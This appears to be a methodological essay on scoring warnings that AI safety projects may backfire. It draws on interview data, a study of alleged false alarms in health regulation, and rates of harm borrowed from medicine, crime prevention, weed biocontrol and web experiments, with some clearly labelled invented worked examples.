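The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, held between March 2023 and February 2024, give some idea of which cases people bring up. The interviewer asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes and grouped the answers by theme.

| Mistake | People who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
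| Communicating poorly with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Being too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Advocating a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting public outreach and policy | 3 |

Most of these are complaints about how a community thinks and behaves, and many could be true without anything having backfired. Excessive theory, for instance, may only have wasted time. The clearest claim of backfire is about the three laboratories, whose existence five people thought was probably bad. But Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because releasing ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention to AI.

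These counts don't show how many interviewees held each view, because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone. The other 12 people may have agreed about the laboratories, disagreed or never considered the question. The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and range of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available, although many of the interviewees criticised it.

The question also selected for failures. The interviewer asked how safety work might prevent a catastrophe in the future, but didn't ask about past work that had gone well. The answers are useful for finding possible backfires, but they can't supply a base rate. They also favour large, visible targets. They include three famous companies but hardly any of the hundreds of small grants that a funder would most like to learn from.

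The same problem arises for whole movements in a dispute about Ngo's essay on pessimization, his term for achieving the opposite of one's goal. Ngo called this outcome surprisingly common. His examples include environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and AI safety advocates whose warnings helped inspire the companies now racing to build AI. He had also named liberalism and transhumanism elsewhere.

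A critic on LessWrong found some of these choices strange. Liberalism, for example, had spread across half the world and dominated it for decades, which hardly looks like achieving the opposite of its goal. The critic also thought Ngo was comparing real movements with imaginary ones that made no mistakes. People who work on a problem are always close to it when it gets worse, so they can look responsible even if they made little difference. The critic thought that the Bolsheviks had probably done worse than a typical replacement would have and that the AI safety community had done much better, but was unsure about environmentalists. Another reader doubted that environmentalists deserved all the blame for the lack of nuclear power, since Britain also struggles to build reservoirs and housing for reasons that have nothing to do with them.

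Ngo's examples can still show how a movement might defeat itself, and most of his essay explains those mechanisms. But to support his claim that this is common, he would need to count the movements that didn't defeat themselves. The critic's replies don't provide that count, because they mostly reassess examples Ngo had already chosen.

### Building a better list

A scorer can avoid much of this bias by listing the actions before asking how any of them turned out. Some funders publish databases of their grants, so she could list every AI safety grant from a given period and have coders judge whether the warning applies to each one. The list would still omit research that companies paid for themselves and proposals that funders rejected. A funder could add its own rejected proposals from private records. This would show how many proposals that fit the warning have no outcome to score, though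 not whether they would have backfired.

Judging every grant would take too long, so the scorer can draw random samples from the marked and unmarked grants separately. Because selection within each group is random, the assumption behind the Begg-Greenes correction holds by design. In an invented example, the warning marks 100 of the 400 grants in a database. Judges find that 5 of 50 randomly chosen marked grants backfired, as did 2 of 40 randomly chosen unmarked ones. That implies about 10 backfires among the 100 marked grants and 15 among the 300 unmarked ones, for a hit rate of 40%, a false alarm rate of 24% and a likelihood ratio of 1.7.

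If the judges had found one backfire among the 40 unmarked grants instead of two, the hit rate would have been 57%. The unmarked grants affect the result most, so the scorer should spend much of her effort on them, even though they are the dullest to read about.

If no such list exists, she can report bounds. For each kind of action, she chooses a plausible range for the share that people discuss, then divides the number discussed by each end of that range. The table does this for the earlier example of 100 actions, as if she knew only about the actions people had discussed.

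| Invented example | Number in discussion | Plausible share discussed | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, backfired | 5.4 | 70% to 95% | 5.7 to 7.7 |
| Unmarked, backfired | 2.0 | 30% to 70% | 2.9 to 6.7 |
| Marked, harmless | 2.7 | 5% to 20% | 14 to 54 |
| Unmarked, harmless | 1.3 | 1% to 5% | 25 to 126 |

From the least to the most favourable combination, the predictive value ranges from 10% to 36% and the likelihood ratio from 0.7 to 7.5. The second range is too wide to show whether the warning is informative, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only the ratio of 1.07 calculated from the discussed cases.

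A complete list of actions narrows the estimates even if nobody judges any more cases. If the scorer learns that there were 100 actions and that the warning marked 33 of them, the predictive value must lie between 17% and 23%, and the likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2.6. Most of the earlier uncertainty came from not knowing how many harmless actions people had ignored.

These narrower bounds still hold only if people have noticed at least 30% of the unmarked backfires. If they had noticed only 5%, there would be about 40 such backfires instead of 4, and the likelihood ratio would be about 0.3, so a mark would be a sign that a project was safer than average. The scorer can't rule this out by studying the discussed cases more closely. A random sample of the undiscussed cases would probably reveal it, because more than half of the unmarked actions would have backfired.

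## An earlier attempt: 88 alleged false alarms in health and environmental regulation

The closest precedent for scoring backfire warnings on disputed history comes from a debate about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a suspected danger before the evidence is conclusive. Critics say this leads to expensive rules against harmless things. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that others had called false alarms of this kind, or "false positives", and accepted only four of them as such.

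### How the authors judged the cases

Hansen and Tickner give the fullest account of the method in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books. The chapter cites one 1998 publication from the American Council on Science and Health for 28 of the 88 cases.

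A case counted as a regulatory false positive if regulators suspected that an activity was risky and acted to reduce the risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from a scale that the UN's climate science panel uses, on which high confidence means 67% to 95%. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as action, but a decision to study the problem further did not.

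For the evidence, the researchers went first to reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and to individual journal articles only if neither had reviewed the subject. If expert panels disagreed, they usually rejected the claim of a false positive. Adding up the verdicts in the chapter's list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Meaning | Cases | Example |
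|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute the evidence | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | Someone raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one risk and ignored others | 7 | Nuclear power |
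| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Both conditions met | 4 | Swine flu |

All four accepted cases come from the United States. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to destroy much of the harvest. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. A 1977 decision required labels on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. The fourth case is the Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and insects in food.

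### Swine flu and mobile phones

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly virus of 1918, and one died. Scientists believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories about flu cycles also suggested one was due. But when British researchers injected six volunteers with the virus, only four developed symptoms, all minor. President Ford went ahead with a vaccination programme, and about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended it over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease.

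Hansen and Tickner accepted the swine flu case as a real false alarm because the government had acted and the disease did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccinating some Americans could not explain why it was absent from every other country. Few historical cases offer such good evidence about what would have happened without government action.

Even so, the missing epidemic doesn't prove there was no risk. If the chance of an epidemic had been 20% (an invented figure), there would still have been an 80% chance that none occurred. Hansen and Tickner themselves say that, even in hindsight, the decision was not obviously wrong given what scientists knew.

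Hansen and Tickner put mobile phones in the unresolved group because they did not think the evidence justified high confidence. Critics had dismissed the fear that phones cause brain cancer, and most official reviews found that phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use. Most of the published results from Interphone, a set of studies in several countries, also showed no link. But a few small studies found slightly more tumours of certain kinds in people who had used phones for longer, and nobody had completed a study of children.

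They were less consistent about what counts as the risk. They decided that nuclear power was not a false positive, partly because critics had considered only accidents and radiation, not radioactive waste or the cost of the electricity. But they counted food irradiation as a false positive after considering only consumers' health, although they couldn't rule out risks to the workers who irradiate the food. If they had treated irradiation the same way as nuclear power, they might have found three false positives instead of four.

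The definition also doesn't account for exaggerated risks. A US government assessment of acid rain found no known damage to most forests but found damage to some sensitive ones, such as high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. That was enough for Hansen and Tickner to call the risk real. A scorer who copied this rule would count a backfire warning as correct whenever a project had a real drawback, even if the project lowered the risk overall.

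### Cox's reply and the uncertain cases

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the idea of the study excellent but objected that its criteria labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". He complained that the researchers had treated claimed statistical associations as known causes, and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. They had also counted fears about dioxin, a toxic pollutant, as real because regulators assumed that children would swallow contaminated soil. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might also explain why the study found so few false positives.

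Hansen and colleagues published a response in the same issue. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that interpreting the science is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They remain confident in their main findings because they examined so many cases. But a large number of cases only helps with mistakes that vary from case to case. It would not correct criteria that were biased towards calling risks real, because the bias would affect all 88 cases in the same direction.

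The count may understate the number of false alarms. An activity needed at least 67% confidence to count as harmless, but the chapter gives no matching figure for a real risk. It can also be very hard to show that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A harmless activity could therefore stay in the unresolved group for decades.

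The official reviews they relied on may be biased in the opposite direction. Zwanenberg et al. (2025) argue that regulators in many places scrutinise evidence unevenly, and that this hides opportunities to reduce possible harm. If so, official panels may dismiss some real risks, and "false positive" verdicts based on those panels could be wrong too.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the uncertain cases.

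| Treatment of the cases | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Leave out the 32 unresolved cases | 4 of 56 | 7% |
| Give each unresolved case a 50% chance of being a false positive (invented) | 20 of 88 | 23% |
| Count every unresolved case as a false positive | 36 of 88 | 41% |
| Also move a quarter of the "real" risks (invented) | 43 of 88 | 49% |

Hansen and Tickner would have accepted an unresolved case as a false positive if the evidence had given 67% confidence that the activity was harmless. If we read that confidence as a probability, then on average no more than about 21 of the 32 unresolved cases should turn out to be false positives. Adding the four accepted cases gives an upper limit of about 25 of 88, or 28%, provided the other verdicts are right.

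Even in the last row of the table, slightly more than half of the allegations fail. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these critics were too quick to call things false alarms, but much weaker evidence that only a twentieth of their examples were sound.

### What 4 out of 88 measures

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, real dangers that regulators failed to act on. Their sample can't show this because it consists only of alleged false positives. It contains no regulations that everyone accepted and no harmless activities that regulators left alone.

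Suppose regulators examine 1,000 activities, of which 400 are harmful and 600 are harmless. They restrict 300 of the harmful ones and 60 of the harmless ones. The false alarm rate is 60/600, or 10%, and the share of restrictions that were mistaken is 60/360, or 17%. Critics then call 88 of the restrictions mistaken, but they are right about only 4. Their success rate is 4/88, or 5%, which matches neither of the other figures. If they had named only those 4, their success rate would have been 100%, even though the regulators had made the same decisions.

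Some of the 88 complaints are very weak. Critics had called global warming, the hole in the ozone layer, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer false alarms. Each of these lowers the share of complaints accepted as false alarms but is no evidence about the typical regulation. Second-hand smoke appears twice more, for breast cancer and for hearing problems, with a different verdict each time.

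Hansen and Tickner suggest that industry groups accuse regulators of overreacting in order to discourage regulation. If so, the number of bad allegations depends partly on lobbying. They also suggest that regulators make few false positives because courts and slow procedures force them to wait for strong evidence. That would weaken the case for more precaution, since regulators who acted on weaker evidence would presumably make more false positives.

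The comparison with false negatives has its own selection problem. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, contained only false negatives. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit false positives but received no suitable examples. Comparing two lists compiled so differently can't show which kind of error is more common.

Allan Mazur's 2004 book came closer to measuring how often warnings are right. Mazur examined 31 warnings about technology and health, mostly from the 1950s and 1960s, with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He took them from an earlier researcher's list of public controversies rather than from cases already called false alarms. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

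That means 42% of the warnings were wrong, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%. The figure applies to warnings that became controversial, which may be more or less reliable than other warnings. Mazur's verdicts are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner cite him for the claims that mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG were false positives, but they classify both as real risks.

Because Mazur had both true and false warnings, he could look for early signs that distinguished them. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than warnings from government officials or campaigners. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which she wrote as a journalist and citizen, is a famous exception. The amount of news coverage made no difference. Mazur found these patterns in the same 31 cases, so they still need testing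 on new ones.

### What carries over to AI safety

Hansen and Tickner printed a verdict for every case, so anyone can redo the counts above or object to the entry for MSG. They also kept a separate category for cases that the evidence couldn't settle. But the chapter gives most cases only a label, and refers readers to Hansen's 2004 master's thesis for the rationale. Anyone scoring backfire warnings should print every verdict and keep a category for unsettled cases, as they did, but should also print the reasons beside each verdict.

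A written definition is just as useful for testing warnings, but it would have to change. Hansen and Tickner excluded the alarm about the MMR vaccine and autism because no regulator had acted on it, even though large studies had found no link. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but a test of warnings needs to count mistakes like this one, because a warning can be wrong whether or not anyone acts on it.

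One lesson the authors drew is that regulators should plan to review their decisions as evidence arrives, much as a scorer should date each verdict and revise it later. They also found that the four false positives had little in common, and took this as a reason for regulators to stay flexible. However, four cases are too few to rule out a simple rule for identifying false alarms.

A list of verdicts also leaves out how much harm each mistake did. Kaivanto (2025) argues that sensible AI policy has to account for the harm from both wrongly blocking an innovation and wrongly allowing one. Hansen and Tickner think wrongly blocking an innovation may do less lasting harm, because regulators can soon correct the mistake. Yet the Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. If a funder wrongly abandons a line of safety research,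 the mistake could last even longer, because there may be no results to reveal it.

The study is hard to copy mainly because of the evidence it relied on. Scientists could keep testing saccharin after the government required a label, and they eventually concluded that the way it causes cancer in rats doesn't apply to people. The Food and Drug Administration had more than 400 animal studies to draw on when it reviewed irradiated food, but it considered only five of them good enough to support the food's safety by themselves.

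Under Hansen and Tickner's rules, most of the disputed AI cases would be unresolved, because events like the founding of OpenAI can't be repeated as controlled experiments and AI safety has no equivalent of the World Health Organization whose verdict both sides would accept. Training techniques are the main exception, since researchers can still test them in controlled comparisons. If all eight of the actions scored earlier were unresolved, the share that backfired could be anything from 0% to 100%.

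## Borrowing rates of harm from other fields

To estimate the chance that a marked project will backfire, a funder needs a base rate, but AI safety has too few settled cases to provide one. Other fields have many more cases: doctors, criminologists, ecologists and software companies have counted how often well-meant actions failed or did damage, some with proper comparison groups. These rates range from under 1% to about a third, so the estimate depends heavily on which field the funder borrows from.

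### What each field counts as harm

| Field | What researchers counted | What they counted as harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1,644 randomised trials of established practices | The practice was no better than an older or lesser treatment | 24% |
| Crime prevention | 574 studies of programmes | Participants had significantly worse crime outcomes than a control group | 3.8% |
| Biological weed control | 512 species released against weeds | The species reduced the population of another plant | 0.8% |
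| Web products | Ideas tested at Microsoft | A measure of success became significantly worse | About 33% |

The figure from medicine is the easiest to misuse. A "medical reversal" happens when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than the one it replaced, or than doing less. *A decade of reversal* (2013) covers ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it and 138 (38%) confirmed it. The rest were inconclusive.

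*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals in 3,017 trials, which it reports as 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, and by definition only an established practice can be reversed. Leaving those trials out gives the 24% in the table. For cancer treatment, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in 1,542 trials, which is 4% of all the trials, or 13% of the 495 that tested established practices.

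A reversal often means only that a treatment was useless. In one of the trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues summarise, two common antidepressants did no more than a placebo for depressed patients with Alzheimer's disease, but they didn't make the depression worse. The result of another trial is much closer to a backfire. People on a weight-loss programme who used a wearable activity tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, compared with 5.9 kg for those who didn't.

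By a rough count, in 4 of the 20 summarised reversals the established practice did significantly worse than the alternative on something it was meant to improve. If the same share held for all 396 reversals, about 5% of the established practices tested would have backfired. This is only a guess, because the 20 examples aren't a random sample, but it shows how far the 24% could overstate the rate of backfire.

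The crime prevention count most closely matches the definition of backfire. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) examined 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a network that collects evidence on social programmes. It counted a programme as harmful if participants had significantly worse crime outcomes than a control group at the latest follow-up. Of the 574 studies, 22 met this criterion.

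A count based only on crime leaves out other effects. Ten of the 22 harmful programmes had neutral or good effects on other outcomes. Conversely, Weisburd, Petersen and Fay (2024), in *The evidence shows that stop and frisk should not be implemented*, found that police stops reduced crime by about 13% but damaged the mental and physical health of the people stopped, who also reported more delinquency. Judged only on crime, the stops did not backfire, but they may still have done more harm than good.

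In biological weed control, ecologists release a weed's natural enemies, usually insects, in a country the weed has invaded. The danger is that the insects will eat other plants. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded the recorded damage on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "massive". They found that 43 of 512 released species (8.4%) had damaged other plants, but only four (0.8%) had reduced another plant's population.

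*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), a newer review, found that 60 of 457 species released against weeds (13.1%) attacked other plants. The rate per release was lower, 122 of 1,517 (8.0%), because ecologists released many of the species more than once. None of these figures measures how often releases backfire, because neither review weighed the damage against the benefits. A beetle that damages a native thistle may still protect far more native plants by controlling a weed.

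Software companies test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Microsoft (2009) reported that about a third of the ideas it tested made things significantly better, a third made no significant difference and a third made things significantly worse. Only about 12% of experiments at Spotify win, according to Rydberg (2026) in *The Real ROI of Experimentation*, but this doesn't imply a higher rate of harm than Microsoft's, because an experiment can fail to win without doing harm.

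Spotify counts 64% of its experiments as informative. These include improvements, detected declines, and neutral results from tests large enough to have found an effect (InfoQ, 2025). If all the wins are among them, declines and these neutral results together make up about 52% of all experiments, so detected declines alone should make up less.

### What pushes the rates up or down

Even if every field used the same definition of harm, differences in how researchers look for it would affect the rates.

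Welsh and Rocque counted only statistically significant harm, so they would have missed many small harms, especially in small studies. But some harmless programmes will look harmful by chance. If 400 of the programmes had made no difference (an invented number), about 10 would have appeared significantly harmful, nearly half of the 22 they found. They acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of error.

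A large website can detect much smaller declines because it has so many users. By contrast, few weed control programmes check for damage after a release, so ecologists' counts include only damage that somebody noticed. Suckling and Sforza doubt that many serious cases went unnoticed.

Longer follow-up can add or remove a finding of harm. Three years after a programme for disruptive boys in Montréal, mothers reported more delinquency among participants, but later follow-ups showed no such harm, so Welsh and Rocque didn't count it. Most evaluations in their field follow people for only 6 or 12 months and would miss harm that takes longer to appear. Web experiments are shorter still, usually lasting days or weeks. Hinz and colleagues excluded species released after 2008 because any damage they caused might not have appeared yet.

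Screening before an action also affects the rate of harm. Before 1960, ecologists either didn't test which plants an insect would eat or tested mainly crops, and 18.2% of the species they released attacked other plants. For species released from 1991 to 2008, after testing became much stricter, the figure was 9.9%. Website owners can withdraw a bad change within hours, so they have little reason to screen ideas carefully before testing them, and their rate of harm is high.

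In medicine, researchers probably prefer to test practices they already doubt, and journals may prefer surprising results. Both preferences would make reversals look more common than they are among all medical practices.

A funder should adjust a rate of harm from another field for that field's differences from AI safety before using it. Funders screen AI safety proposals, but they can't test a new laboratory on a small scale first, and any harm may take a decade to appear. This suggests a higher rate of harm than in weed control. But many research grants are probably too small to raise the risk noticeably, which suggests a lower rate than for changes to a website.

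### Counting outside evidence as imaginary cases

Because a prior in the beta-binomial model acts like extra cases, a funder can use an outside rate without trusting it completely by choosing how many cases it is worth. Suppose she counts it as *m* imaginary cases with a backfire rate of *r*, and *k* of *n* real AI safety cases backfired. Then:

estimated base rate = (*m* × *r* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*)

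In an invented example, the outside rate is 10%, and 3 of 8 AI safety cases backfired. If the outside evidence counts as 10 more cases, one of them a backfire, the estimate is 4/18, or 22%. The last column of the table shows the estimate after a warning with an invented likelihood ratio of 2.

| Outside evidence counts as | Estimated base rate | Chance of backfire if marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cases | 38% | 55% |
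| 2 cases | 32% | 48% |
| 10 cases | 22% | 36% |
| 50 cases | 14% | 24% |

The estimated chance that a marked project will backfire is about one in two with little borrowing and about one in four with heavy borrowing. These estimates are also less certain than they look. In the 10-case row, the 95% credible interval for the base rate runs from 7% to 43%, which gives a predictive value between 13% and 61%.

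Statisticians call this kind of discounting a power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the outside data to a power between 0 and 1. For simple counts, this means multiplying each count by the power. If the 10% came from 50 backfires among 500 outside actions, a power of 0.02 would reduce them to 1 backfire among 10. A power of 1 would count all 500 in full, and the eight AI safety cases would barely affect the result.

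### How large should the discount be?

The number of imaginary cases should depend on how much backfire rates vary between fields, not on how many cases the outside researchers collected. If the true rates have an average of *r* and a standard deviation of *s*, the outside evidence is worth about:

*m* = *r* × (1 − *r*) / *s*² − 1

If the rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, the outside evidence counts as about 10 cases. With a standard deviation of 17 points, it counts as about 2. To count it as 50 cases, the funder would have to believe that the rates typically differ from the average by only about 4 points.

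Welsh and Rocque's results show that rates of harm can vary widely within one field. Scared Straight takes young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime, and 2 of the 7 studies of it found harm. So did 5 of 32 studies of boot camps, but only 1 of 53 studies of anti-bullying programmes. Seven of the 15 types of programme had no harmful results.

If each type of programme counts equally, the average rate of harm is about 6%, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. By the formula, the 574 studies together are worth about 7 cases for predicting the rate for a new type of crime programme, or roughly 10 after allowing for chance results in the smaller groups. AI safety presumably differs from these programmes more than they differ from one another, so counting the crime evidence as 50 cases would be hard to justify.

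A rate may not carry over even within one company. Bing (2013) noted that fewer than a third of tested ideas improved what they were meant to improve, and that the share was lower at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which its engineers had already optimised. Kohavi's *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* put Bing's success rate at about 10–20%, against an average of a third across Microsoft.

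Researchers running clinical trials face a similar choice when they borrow results from earlier patients, who may differ from the new ones. One solution is a robust prior, which combines an outside estimate with a much vaguer one and shifts weight between them as results arrive. Suppose the funder gives an 80% weight to the 10% outside rate, treated as if it came from 50 cases, and a 20% weight to a uniform prior. If 1 of 8 AI safety cases backfired, the weight on the outside rate would rise to 93% and the estimated base rate would be 11%. If 3 of the 8 had backfired, the weight would fall to 59% and the estimate would be 24%.

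This protects the funder from relying on a field that is a poor match, but it assumes that the eight cases are a fair sample of AI safety work. If they came from public discussion, they probably include too many backfires, and the robust prior would then discount a good outside rate because the sample is biased.

### Is any field similar enough?

A sceptic could object that no field resembles AI safety closely enough for its rates of harm to apply. Criminologists can repeat a programme in another city and count arrests, but nobody can repeat the founding of OpenAI. A new AI laboratory also changes how its rivals behave, while an insect's diet doesn't depend on what other ecologists do.

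The usual reply is that a funder who ignores outside rates is also assuming a prior. If she uses the raw 3 in 8, she is giving outside evidence the weight of zero cases. If she starts from a uniform prior instead, she is assuming an average backfire rate of 50% and a 90% chance that more than a tenth of projects backfire. Her estimate after 3 backfires in 8 cases would then be 40%. People who find those assumptions extreme are already using outside information, and it would be better to state it.

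This reply is right about priors, but it doesn't show which field to borrow from. The next table combines three of the real rates above with the invented example of 3 backfires in 8 cases. The rates are unadjusted, even though the one for weed control isn't a rate of backfire.

| Source of the outside rate | Base rate, outside evidence worth 10 cases | Base rate, worth 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weed control (0.8%) | 17% | 6% |
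| Crime prevention (3.8%) | 19% | 8% |
| Microsoft (about 33%) | 35% | 34% |

At a likelihood ratio of 2, the predictive value ranges from 29% to 52% in the middle column and from 11% to 51% in the last. A heavy discount therefore reduces but doesn't eliminate the error from choosing the wrong field.

The sceptic's objection has less force when outside evidence is used to question an extreme estimate than when it is used to produce a precise one. If someone claims that half of all AI safety projects backfire, it is relevant that the rate was below 4% for crime programmes and only about a third for Microsoft's ideas, even though those hadn't needed much screening. The claim could still be true, but its supporters would need to explain why AI safety is so much worse.

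To borrow a rate responsibly, a funder should be able to meet four conditions:

1. The outside count uses the same definition of harm, or she can convert it. Medical reversals fail this test unless someone separates the harmful treatments from the useless ones.
2. The outside count includes actions that went well or made no difference.
3. She has adjusted for known differences in screening and follow-up time. A discount allows for differences whose direction she doesn't know, but it doesn't correct a bias she already knows about.
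4. After those adjustments, she has no particular reason to expect AI safety's rate to be higher or lower than the outside one.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. A funder of small research grants might come close, but someone starting a major laboratory probably couldn't.

### Why a warning's hit rate is harder to borrow

A funder who borrows a base rate from another field assumes that actions in both fields backfire about equally often. To borrow a hit rate, the funder must also assume that people apply the same warning and that harmful actions show the same signs in both fields.

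The criminologist Joan McCord gave a well-known backfire warning about crime prevention. She argued that programmes which bring young offenders together can increase crime, because the participants encourage one another's bad behaviour. Welsh and Rocque could classify 19 of the 22 harmful programmes by age and format, and 14 of those 19 worked with groups. The warning "be wary of group programmes" therefore has a hit rate of 74%.

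But Welsh and Rocque don't give the number of group programmes among the other 552 studies, though they note that many effective programmes for young offenders are group programmes too. If 74% of the programmes in the other studies also worked with groups, the warning would be worthless. So using 74% for a warning about useful AI research would be a mistake.

Weed control has better data, because ecologists test what an insect eats before they release it. Hinz and colleagues identified 132 separate cases of insects attacking other plants and judged that the earlier tests had predicted 70 of them, or could have, a hit rate of 53%. In 58 of the other 62 cases, nobody had tested the plant that the insect later attacked. If we count only plants that ecologists had tested, the hit rate is 70 out of 74, or 95%.

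The hit rate also changed as ecologists chose better plants to test. The tests predicted 33% of the attacks by species released between 1961 and 1990, and 70% of those by species released between 1991 and 2008. If a hit rate can double within one field, there is little reason to expect another field to have the same rate.

These figures leave out the insects that ecologists rejected because of a bad test result, a gap that also affects other warnings people heed. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, reviews five species that successfully controlled weeds in the United States. Tests had generally predicted the risk to other plants accurately or overestimated it, but the paper concludes that regulators would probably not approve any of the five today. This is evidence that strict screening causes false alarms, but five successes chosen in hindsight can't show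 how often.

A funder can combine an outside base rate with a likelihood ratio estimated from AI safety cases, as in the worked example. But a likelihood ratio calculated from a hit rate in weed control and a false alarm rate in crime prevention would not describe any warning that people have used.

The crime studies could still help test a general warning, such as "be wary of programmes that give the people they are meant to restrain more contact with one another or more resources". Blind coders could apply it to all 574 programmes, and the 22 harmful ones would be enough to estimate its hit rate to within about 21 percentage points. A likelihood ratio close to 1 would be some reason to doubt similar rules about AI, while a high one would make the rule worth testing on AI safety projects.
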